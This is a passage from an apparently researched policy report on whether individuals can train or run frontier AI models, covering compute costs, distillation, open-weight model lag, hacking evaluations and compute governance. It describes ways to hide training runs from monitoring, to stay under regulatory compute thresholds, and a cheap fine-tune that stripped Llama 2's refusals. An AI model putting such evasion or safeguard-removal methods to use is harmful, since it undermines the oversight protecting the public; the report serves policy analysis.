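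These successes mostly involve companies that were not trying to hide. Epoch AI often learns of a site because the owner has announced it, so its record does not show how many secret sites it would miss. It also warns that data centres under 100 megawatts are harder to find, and that together they use a significant amount of power. A site of 10 or 20 megawatts looks much like a bank's data centre.

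Satellite photographs also don't show what the chips are doing, since one building can serve chatbot users and train several models at once. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute is probably outside the leading laboratories, so a developer that rented capacity from an ordinary cloud company would not add a new building to the photographs.

A developer could also split a run across thirty 10-megawatt sites, none of which would stand out. Together they would supply the roughly 300 megawatts that Astra's run seems to have drawn. The sites would have to exchange data over long-distance lines, which slows training unless the developer changes the method, and they would still need the same 100,000 chips in total. Splitting a run could therefore help a government or a rich company hide it, but it wouldn't help someone who can't afford the chips.

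### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known objection to this is DeepSeek's V3. In its technical report, the company said the final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that came to $5.576 million. Many people took this for the cost of building a model as good as America's best.

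DeepSeek disclosed in the same report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the 2,048 H800 chips, which DeepSeek owned but counted at a rental price. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in early 2025 that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. If final runs took 10 to 23% of R&D compute at DeepSeek, as they did at the companies Denain and Wu studied, then the R&D compute behind V3, including the earlier experiments, cost roughly $25 million to $58 million.

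DeepSeek still trained V3 efficiently. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, published five months earlier, took about 31 million H100-hours, eleven times as many chip-hours on a somewhat better chip. Epoch AI observes that a shortage of compute pushes companies like DeepSeek to try risky ideas that save a lot of it, while richer rivals tend to stick to proven methods.

On DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was about level with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. OpenAI's newer o1 model, which reasons at length before answering, was well ahead in mathematics. Whether DeepSeek relied on someone else's frontier model is disputed. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has denied doing so deliberately for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, but accepts that text from the web contains answers that OpenAI's models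 wrote.

V3 is evidence that a skilled company with thousands of chips can follow the frontier within a year for tens of millions of dollars. Even the widely cited figure of $5.6 million is over a hundred times what a lone individual has.

### Copying a stronger model

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is much cheaper than training a model from scratch, and one person can do it. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published a model called s1. They took an open-weight model from Alibaba and fine-tuned it, or trained it a little further, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, and would have cost less than $100.

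On competition mathematics, s1 beat o1-preview, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. But s1 was specialized, and the full o1 was already available and stronger. The few dollars covered only the last step, in which the researchers fine-tuned a model that Alibaba had paid to develop, using reasoning written by a model that Google had paid to develop.

Companies distil on an industrial scale. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Denain and Wu mention this as a possible reason why MiniMax could spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms. According to Mint, these customers probably include rival laboratories training on Claude's answers. That share would be around $2 billion of the $33 billion in revenue from the first nine months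 of the year, but nobody has published how much of it paid for distillation.

Distillation lets a developer get closer to the capabilities of a leading model for less money, but it requires that the leading model already exist. It therefore weakens the claim that only a few can have a capable model much more than the claim that only a few can build one at the frontier.

### Training over the internet

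A group might also pool its computers instead of paying for a data centre. But chips in a normal training run exchange huge amounts of data many times a minute, which home and office connections cannot carry. Developers of decentralised training reduce this traffic by having each machine train alone for a while, then compress and share its changes to the model.

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this approach for INTELLECT-1, which it completed in November 2024. Training ran for 42 days on up to 14 servers across three continents, each with eight H100s. That makes at most 113,000 chip-hours, less than 1/270 of what Meta had used for its largest Llama 3.1 model that summer. The model was small and well behind the best of its day. In March 2026 the Covenant project reported a model about seven times as large, trained in a similar way, that scored roughly as well as one Meta had released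 in July 2023.

These two projects are more independent than s1 because they did not start from another company's weights. But they were years behind the frontier, and participants needed expensive hardware, since a server with eight H100s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Decentralised training matters more as a way to avoid detection than as a way for one person to build a frontier model. If it ever works at the scale of Astra's run, satellite images will show nothing unusual, though someone will still have had to buy the chips.

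### Is AI shrinking the team?

Labor is the input most likely to shrink, because AI now does some of the work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People supervised that work. The figure needs outside confirmation because Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

A more concrete case is Bun, Anthropic's tool for running JavaScript programs. In July 2026, AI ported its 535,496 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days with one engineer supervising, a job that would have taken a team of people far longer. But a port is nearly ideal work for a model because the old program defines the right answer and tests can check the new one against it, whereas someone designing a frontier model has no finished version to check against.

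The laboratories have not become smaller. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the prospectus, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Over a slightly longer period, Anthropic's headcount rose from about 300 to about 5,000. So far the company has used the extra productivity to do more, and a competitor with less ambition or less money would probably be needed to show how few people can build a frontier model.

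Agents that replace engineers also cost money to run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. For one person, using agents instead of engineers moves part of the cost from salaries to compute, where the gap with frontier labs is already widest.

Opinions differ on how good the substitutes are. *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026) reports that its early testers found Astra could help them choose and train models, label data and debug whole systems, for under $6 an hour. But in November, Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic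 warned investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress.

### Compute, money or people

The need for a large staff is the weakest part of the reply. DeepSeek managed with a few hundred people, and a model may soon make up for much of the skill that a small group lacks. With Astra's help, one person could already train a modest model that would have needed a specialist team a few years ago.

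A person with modest resources could not afford to build a frontier model. A billionaire or a large criminal organisation could afford the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year, and many governments could afford several billion.

Compute is the strongest part, because even those richer actors cannot turn money into chips immediately. Anthropic had more than $100 billion in the bank but still had to use $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, which it told investors cost significantly more than capacity it had booked years ahead. AI that replaces engineers does not reduce the need for chips, and chips on that scale come from few suppliers and need buildings and power that outsiders can usually see.

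This strength applies only to the frontier. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year, so the need for chips will do less each year to stop others from matching today's best model.

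## How long before a new capability can be run at home?

Someone who wants to run today's best AI capabilities privately can wait until training such a model is cheap enough for one person, which would take roughly three to ten years on published estimates of how fast costs fall. They can also wait for a company to publish the weights of a model that is about as good, which in 2026 has usually taken four to seven months. For a model that runs on one graphics card at home, the wait is about a year. The wait therefore depends much more on what a handful of developers publish than on what one person can afford to train.

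### Why capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the spread with a simple model. A developer first turns money into compute, and the amount depends on the price and speed of chips. The developer then turns compute into a trained model, and its quality depends on the training methods, or algorithms. In symbols:

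compute = H(investment)

performance = A(compute) = A(H(investment))

H stands for hardware price performance and A for algorithmic efficiency. Pilz and colleagues call the two together compute efficiency, meaning the performance a developer gets for a given sum of money, provided there is enough training data. Performance here is a technical score, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as writing working code. Performance tends to rise smoothly, but a capability may appear abruptly once performance is high enough.

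Both steps improve every year. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition about every nine months. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or nearly fourfold each year. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

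Falling costs let more people afford to train a model of a given performance (the access effect) and give everyone a better model for the same money (the performance effect). Suppose that some hacking ability would cost $1 billion to train today and that the cost falls tenfold every year. A laboratory that spends $500 million per model reaches the ability next year, when it costs $100 million. A company with $20 million gets there a year later, and a person with $10,000 gets there five years from now. By then the laboratory's $500 million buys as much training as $50 trillion would today, so the laboratory will probably have found abilities that the person can't approach.

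This is why large investors tend to find dangerous capabilities first. If only a very capable model can exploit software flaws, the developers with the most compute will be the first to train one, though they may not notice the ability until someone tests for it. The same fall in costs later lets others train a model with that ability, even if the first developer keeps its weights secure. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the interval before others can do this the "critical period".

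Some specialised models are exceptions, because they never needed much compute. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Training it took about 10²⁰ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers), roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply that an H100 chip does about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour of training, so training AlphaFold would take about 50 chip-hours and cost about $125 at the rental price used earlier. Pilz and colleagues worry that similar tools could help someone design a weapon. Monitoring the largest training runs would not reveal such a model.

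The model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from better chips and methods, and that people can use only models they trained themselves. But AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. That widens the leaders' advantage but does not delay the individual, whose wait for a given capability depends on how fast its cost falls. Secrecy does cause some delay. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023, so outsiders have to rediscover unpublished methods or hire people who know them. The assumption that people use only their own models is the least realistic, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge.

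Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should oversee the largest developers and use the critical period to prepare. But they concede that overseeing compute and building defenses may both be inadequate if models enable individuals to cause significant harm or are inherently uncontrollable. Governments might then have to prevent the development of such models, for instance through a moratorium on particular research. They doubt that even global coordination and strict oversight of compute would fully control the spread.

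This is a considerable concession from supporters of compute oversight, because sceptics of regulation have in mind a lone individual who can do great harm. But the concession is conditional, and as far as the trial with novices can show, models have not yet met the condition for biology. In computer crime, the damage one person has done so far has been serious but limited.

### Waiting to train it alone

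If the cost of reaching today's frontier falls by the same factor every year, an individual's wait is

years = ln(cost now / budget) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula counts how many times one has to divide the cost by the yearly factor before it fits the budget. Suppose a frontier model costs $500 million to train, the low end of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra's final run, and one person has $10,000. The cost must fall by a factor of 50,000. At a threefold fall each year, it would be about $8,500 after ten years.

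The answer depends heavily on the yearly factor, and published estimates of it range from about 3 to 60. These estimates cover only the compute needed, so the last column below also accounts for cheaper chips, assuming that the compute a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until $10,000 is enough | Years if chips also get cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9.8 | 7.5 |
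| 6 times | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 16 times | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| 60 times | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The lowest factor, nearly three per year, comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score at predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated a factor of about six. The two highest factors come from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post published the same month from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI.

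The MIRI post and the study by Ho and colleagues measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied mainly pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The post covers models from 2023 to 2025, uses broader tests of ability, and also counts gains from later training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. The figures of 16 and 60 come from averaging the same data in different ways, so neither is precise.

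Two models in Epoch AI's data show how such a steep fall can happen. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Gemma 2 9B, which Google released in June 2024, took 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or one forty-ninth as much. It scored about two points below the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on Epoch AI's overall index, a difference within the margin of error. But Google trained Gemma 2 9B partly on a larger model's outputs, and its FLOP figure doesn't include the compute used to train that larger model. At Grok 4's rate, training even this small model would have cost about half a million dollars in chip time, fifty times the individual's budget.

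Comparisons of training compute also understate the resources that newer models need. A commenter on the MIRI post points out that training compute used to be a good proxy for the resources an ability required, but is now a weaker one because reasoning models use a lot of compute on each answer. A model that takes little compute to train may therefore need a lot to run.

A larger budget helps less than a faster fall in cost. Someone with $50,000 instead of $10,000 would save about a year and a half at the threefold rate and less than five months at the sixtyfold rate. The formula leaves out failed experiments, data and the skill to manage a training run, and assumes that the rate holds for years. Few people who wanted a capable model for a crime would wait that long when they could download one.

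### Waiting for someone to publish it

Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. On average, the best open-weight model was four months behind the world's best model, measured back to the last date when the world's best model was not clearly better. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

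The rule favoured the open models, since Epoch AI counted one as having caught up if there was at least a 5% chance that it was better. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. It gives two other reasons the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, and the comparison leaves out unreleased models.

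*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the online forum *LessWrong*, estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers who run Chinese models through other companies' servers may get a degraded version, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

The lag also varies with the choice of test. In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the software developer yaroslavvb (2026) put it level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found GLM-5.2's general capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

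The UK's AISI measured hacking in more detail. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, a lag of four months. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model may stall from a lack of planning ability rather than hacking skill.

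AISI warns that these tests don't support conclusions about other capabilities. The four-month lag in hacking, for example, can't be used to predict when open-weight models will match closed ones at planning a biology experiment. Even within hacking, AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jumps it saw from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

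In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step company network attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, completed it in one of ten attempts. In this early test, only about three months separated the first success by any model from the first by a model that people could soon download.

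On average, however, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models had to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine, while the leading models achieved it in 20 cases on average. The lag is therefore short for someone who needs an occasional success against a weak network and longer for someone who needs reliability or a sophisticated attack.

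A newer estimate is closer to the long end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The two institutes used different tests, so the figures don't prove that the lag is growing again, but they also give no reason to expect it to keep shrinking.

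### Running the model

The main constraint on running a downloaded model at home is memory, because the computer has to hold all of the model's weights while it runs. Developers often compress each weight to half a byte, which reduces quality somewhat. A model with 35 billion weights then takes about 17.5 gigabytes and fits on a top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory.

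Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that could run on a single card of this kind, which then cost under $2,500, matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. One of them, EXAONE 4.0 32B from the Korean company LG, answered 74% of a set of very hard science questions correctly in July 2025, compared with 75% for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

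More recent scores suggest that the wait is still about a year. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index in February 2026. The frontier had reached that level about eleven months earlier, around the end of March 2025, when Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that scored 144.6. The Qwen score has a wide margin of error, so the true lag could be anywhere from a few months to fourteen.

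Ahmad Osman, a speaker at a 2026 conference for AI engineers, made a slower forecast (AI Engineer, 2026). He expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to fit on one RTX 5090 in late 2027, and he called this forecast conservative. GLM-5.2 was some months behind the closed models, so his date is nearly two years after they reached that level.

The best open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 44 gaming cards. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would take 18 chips, which in practice means renting three servers with eight chips each. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the servers cost $60 an hour, so $10,000 would last about a week.

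That is expensive for someone who asks a few questions a day, because the chips cost the same when they are idle. Paying a company that runs the model for many customers at once is much cheaper. AISI measured cost in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. At the developers' advertised prices, a simulated network attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek's model was less capable on that test. Users of a hosted service give up privacy. A person can avoid this by renting chips and installing the model on them, which is still affordable for one person for a few days.

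### Buying more performance

Developers used to improve models mainly by spending more on training. They now also get better results by letting a model work for longer on each problem, which takes more inference compute. As a result, someone who can pay for more compute can get better performance from the same model than someone who can't.

Lyptus Research measured the effect of a larger token limit on hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. It rated models by the length of task they could handle, counted in the time a human would need. GPT-5.3 Codex handled tasks of about 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that this task length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so five times as many tokens gave the same gain as about ten months of progress. Open-weight models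 lagged by 5.7 months in the same study.

Spending more on inference could more than make up for using an older model if open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens as GPT-5.3 Codex did. They may not, since GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 in AISI's simulated network up to step 11 and then stalled.

At these prices, one person can afford the extra tokens. With GLM-5.2, $10,000 would pay for over 200 of AISI's 100-million-token runs. A company or government with $10 million could pay for more than 200,000 runs and attack or protect a thousand times as many systems. As long as performance levels off at a modest cost per task, the richer user's advantage is mostly that it can make more attempts.

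The advantage is greater if performance keeps rising at very high levels of spending. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software tests has fallen by a factor of about five to ten per year. It also finds that much recent progress on difficult tests came only from models that cost more to run. Similar access and performance effects therefore apply to inference, since last year's results get cheaper while the newest ones can get more expensive.

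The formula for training costs also works here. Suppose a laboratory shows that a model can do something dangerous with $1 million of inference compute. Even if an equally good open-weight model came out the next day, a person with $10,000 would have to wait until the price had fallen a hundredfold. That would take two years if the price fell tenfold per year and nearly three if it fell fivefold. For such a capability, the lag before an equally good open-weight model appears would be much shorter than an individual's wait.

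### What could change the wait

Developers of open-weight models can delay home use of a new capability by holding back the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay was short, and the weights were public by mid-October. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that the model had turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The effect would be much larger if a few Chinese companies permanently stopped releasing weights, because they now publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

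Distillation can shorten the lag. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspect GLM-5.2 is an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. If the accusations are true, the lag depends partly on how well American companies can detect and block customers who copy their models.

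Pilz and colleagues describe two other ways for followers to catch up. On some tasks, better performance eventually stops being useful, as with reading handwritten digits, which computers have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Leaders then can't usefully improve any further, and everyone else eventually matches them. The gap could also narrow if the leading developers slowed down to work on safety while others did not.

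Theft would remove the lag. A state or large criminal group that stole a frontier model's weights could use the model immediately without paying to train it. If the thieves then put the weights online, an individual could download them the same day, although the model would probably be too big for a home computer and need rented chips.

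## What do compute governance proposals control, and what do they leave out?

Compute governance means using control over AI chips and data centres to oversee AI development. The measures that governments have adopted or nearly adopted apply to companies that train large models or that rent out or export chips. None of them covers a person who runs a finished model at home, and most of their supporters think that is right. A much stricter draft treaty would also cover people who train fairly small models on rented chips, but the proposal acknowledges that nobody can stop the use of weights that are already public.

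### Why chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for this approach. Its 19 authors include researchers at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They start with what a developer needs: data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who obtains them can copy them for almost nothing. Chips are easier to govern because they are physical objects.

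Large clusters of chips are detectable, since their buildings and power supplies are hard to hide. Chips are also excludable, meaning whoever holds one can keep others from using it. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed, while a company's talent has no comparable measure. Very few firms design or manufacture the chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre AI chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote, and in 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips that designers ordered from outside factories.

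Sastry and colleagues rate trained models on the same properties and score them low on both detectability and quantifiability. A lone individual needs a trained model, not the chips that trained it, so the advantages of governing chips largely disappear by the time that person gets involved.

Governments could use their control over chips in three ways. First, they could monitor who is training what, for example by making cloud companies report very large jobs or by keeping a registry that tracks each AI chip from the factory to a data centre. Second, they could steer resources by giving compute to defensive research or denying it to reckless developers. Third, they could enforce rules through the chips themselves. A chip might need a licence that a regulator renews periodically, or a very large training run might start only after several parties had approved it, much as some nuclear weapons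 need more than one authorised person to unlock them. The researchers who proposed these measures disagree about which would be desirable, and think some would be justified only by extreme risks.

Sastry and colleagues think that some rules have to apply before models are in use, to the few organisations that train them. Their reasons are that governments can't find every running copy of a model, especially a stolen one, and that a single user could do great harm. Sceptics of regulation agree on both points but conclude that rules on AI will fail.

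Sastry and colleagues' first recommendation is to exclude consumer hardware and non-AI chips from compute governance, to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. This exempts nearly all chips, since data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. It also exempts a good deal of computing that could be dangerous. With $200 and one chip, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, until it answered most of the harmful requests it had been trained to refuse. As training gets cheaper, Sastry and colleagues expect "ungovernable" compute, as they call it, to put more and more risky capabilities within reach.

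### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has legal duties, such as telling the government about a model and testing it for dangerous abilities. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can calculate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, an older chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second. In a week it performs at most 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so reaching 10²⁵ in that time would take about 53,000 of them.

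Heim and Koessler admit that training compute is a crude measure of danger. More compute usually makes a model better at its training task, which usually gives it more abilities, which usually means more risk, but each of these links is loose. They defend thresholds as a first filter. A developer can estimate its compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. A cloud company can confirm the amount without seeing the developer's secrets. And a developer that trains with less compute to avoid the rules usually gets a worse model. The precautions a model needs should then depend on tests of its actual abilities. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly measures a contaminant's concentration and does a full risk assessment only if it is high.

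The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that fixed limits are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler reply that she neglects the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the regulations that use them.

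The reply answers half of her objection. If a threshold catches a harmless model, later tests will show that it is harmless, and the developer will have lost some time and money. But if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody has to test it, so testing can't correct the mistake. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many dangerous models a threshold misses, and the most likely reasons for a miss are distillation and heavy inference.

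Training GPT-4 took about twice the EU's training-compute threshold. Gemma 2 9B nearly matched GPT-4 with less than a twentieth of the threshold, partly because Google used distillation, training it on a larger model's outputs. Under the guidance in the EU's law, developers should count the compute they use to generate those outputs, but apparently not the far greater compute used to train the larger model.

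Heim and Koessler would count even less compute, including only pre-training. In the models they knew, fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and no more than about 14% in any of them. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and measuring the compute each time would be a burden. But Heim and Koessler also report that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model pre-trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore perform like one that took between 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵, yet fall below the EU's limit if the law counted only pre-training. They would allow for this when setting the threshold and would have evaluators test the improved model.

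Heavy inference is a different problem because the extra compute is used after the training threshold has been applied. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the thresholds in existing rules and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. It also lists four ways, identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, to get frontier capabilities while staying below a training limit: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model that is already trained, or using far more inference compute than usual. Users can do the last of these themselves by paying for more tokens, and the Lyptus study of hacking found that this can get better results from the same model.

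*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests that regulators count inference compute as well as training compute when they judge a model's performance. This might help with hosted models, whose providers know how much compute each customer uses. With an open-weight model, the amount of inference compute depends on whoever downloads it, and the developer can neither predict nor measure it. A regulator could ask how the model performs with a very large amount of inference compute, but that would be part of the testing done after a model crosses the threshold.

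Compute thresholds do not apply to a lone individual who only runs a model, or to most people who modify one. Fine-tuning s1, a low-cost reasoning model from Stanford, took roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a millionth of the EU's threshold. Any legal duties fall on the developer of the original model.

### Regulating companies instead

One alternative is to regulate companies rather than individual models, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The rules would apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development, and would cover how it handles risk generally, including in models it has not released.

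Regulating companies by their total spending on R&D compute would cover models that a rich company distills from its own larger ones. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion in 2024, would be covered, and so would any small model it distilled from a large one. A company also could not avoid the duties by relying on heavy inference, because they would not depend on how much compute went into training a particular model.

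A billion-dollar limit would do much less about the companies that follow the frontier. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent between $100 million and $250 million in a year, well below that limit, yet a lone individual can download models from companies like these. Lowering the limit to $100 million would formally include them, but both are Chinese, so an American or European regulator could do little except restrict their business in its own market.

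### Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

Most AI developers rent their chips, so cloud providers are a useful source of information. Know-your-customer rules would require providers to verify the identity of their large customers and report some of them, as banks do with account holders. According to Sastry and colleagues, a provider could do much of this with information it already has, such as how many chip-hours a customer uses, what type of chip, and how the chips are connected.

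President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to write rules covering foreign customers who rented enough compute to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Training one would have cost at least $100 million at the time, so the rules would not have affected any individual, university laboratory or start-up. The department proposed rules in January 2024, and a year later President Trump revoked the order.

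Another version took effect on 19 November 2026 through export law. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export because the provider ships nothing to the customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS (2026) now says that remote access must not be used to get around the restrictions.

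Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires exporters to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Compute is significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is about 760 H100s, by the chip's usual rating. The limit applies to the combined total of all linked data centres. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, and one that was already doing so has 90 days to get it.

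A supplier must ask whether a foreign data centre has customers from the restricted countries, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Avoiding the question does not protect the supplier, because export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it.

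The rule should make it much harder for a Chinese company to rent a cluster as large as those at the frontier, but companies can still rent smaller clusters below the limit. With 760 chips of the kind it used, DeepSeek could have trained V3 in about five months. A company might also rent from several unlinked data centres.

BIS may not have the authority to regulate the renting itself. It supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House of Representatives has passed it.

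A lone individual is far below these limits. Renting 760 H100s costs about $1,900 an hour, so $50,000 would last a little over a day. Someone who rents three servers to run the open-weight model Kimi K3 privately uses 24 chips, about 3% of the limit, and the limit matters only for customers from the restricted countries. To notice this person, a provider would have to investigate everyone who spends $60 an hour. It would then know who had rented the chips but not what they were doing with them.

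### Export controls, location checks and on-chip mechanisms

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has expanded the restrictions several times. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the type of chip, the destination and the customer. The November rule added licence requirements for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a risk that buyers will pass chips on.

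The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced. One repealed provision would have put some model weights under export control. It covered finished models directly, but it exempted published weights, so it would not have affected someone who downloads them.

Smuggling is the main weakness of export controls, and Congress is close to passing a law to address it. In early December 2026 the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking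 tools. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but this one was not yet law.

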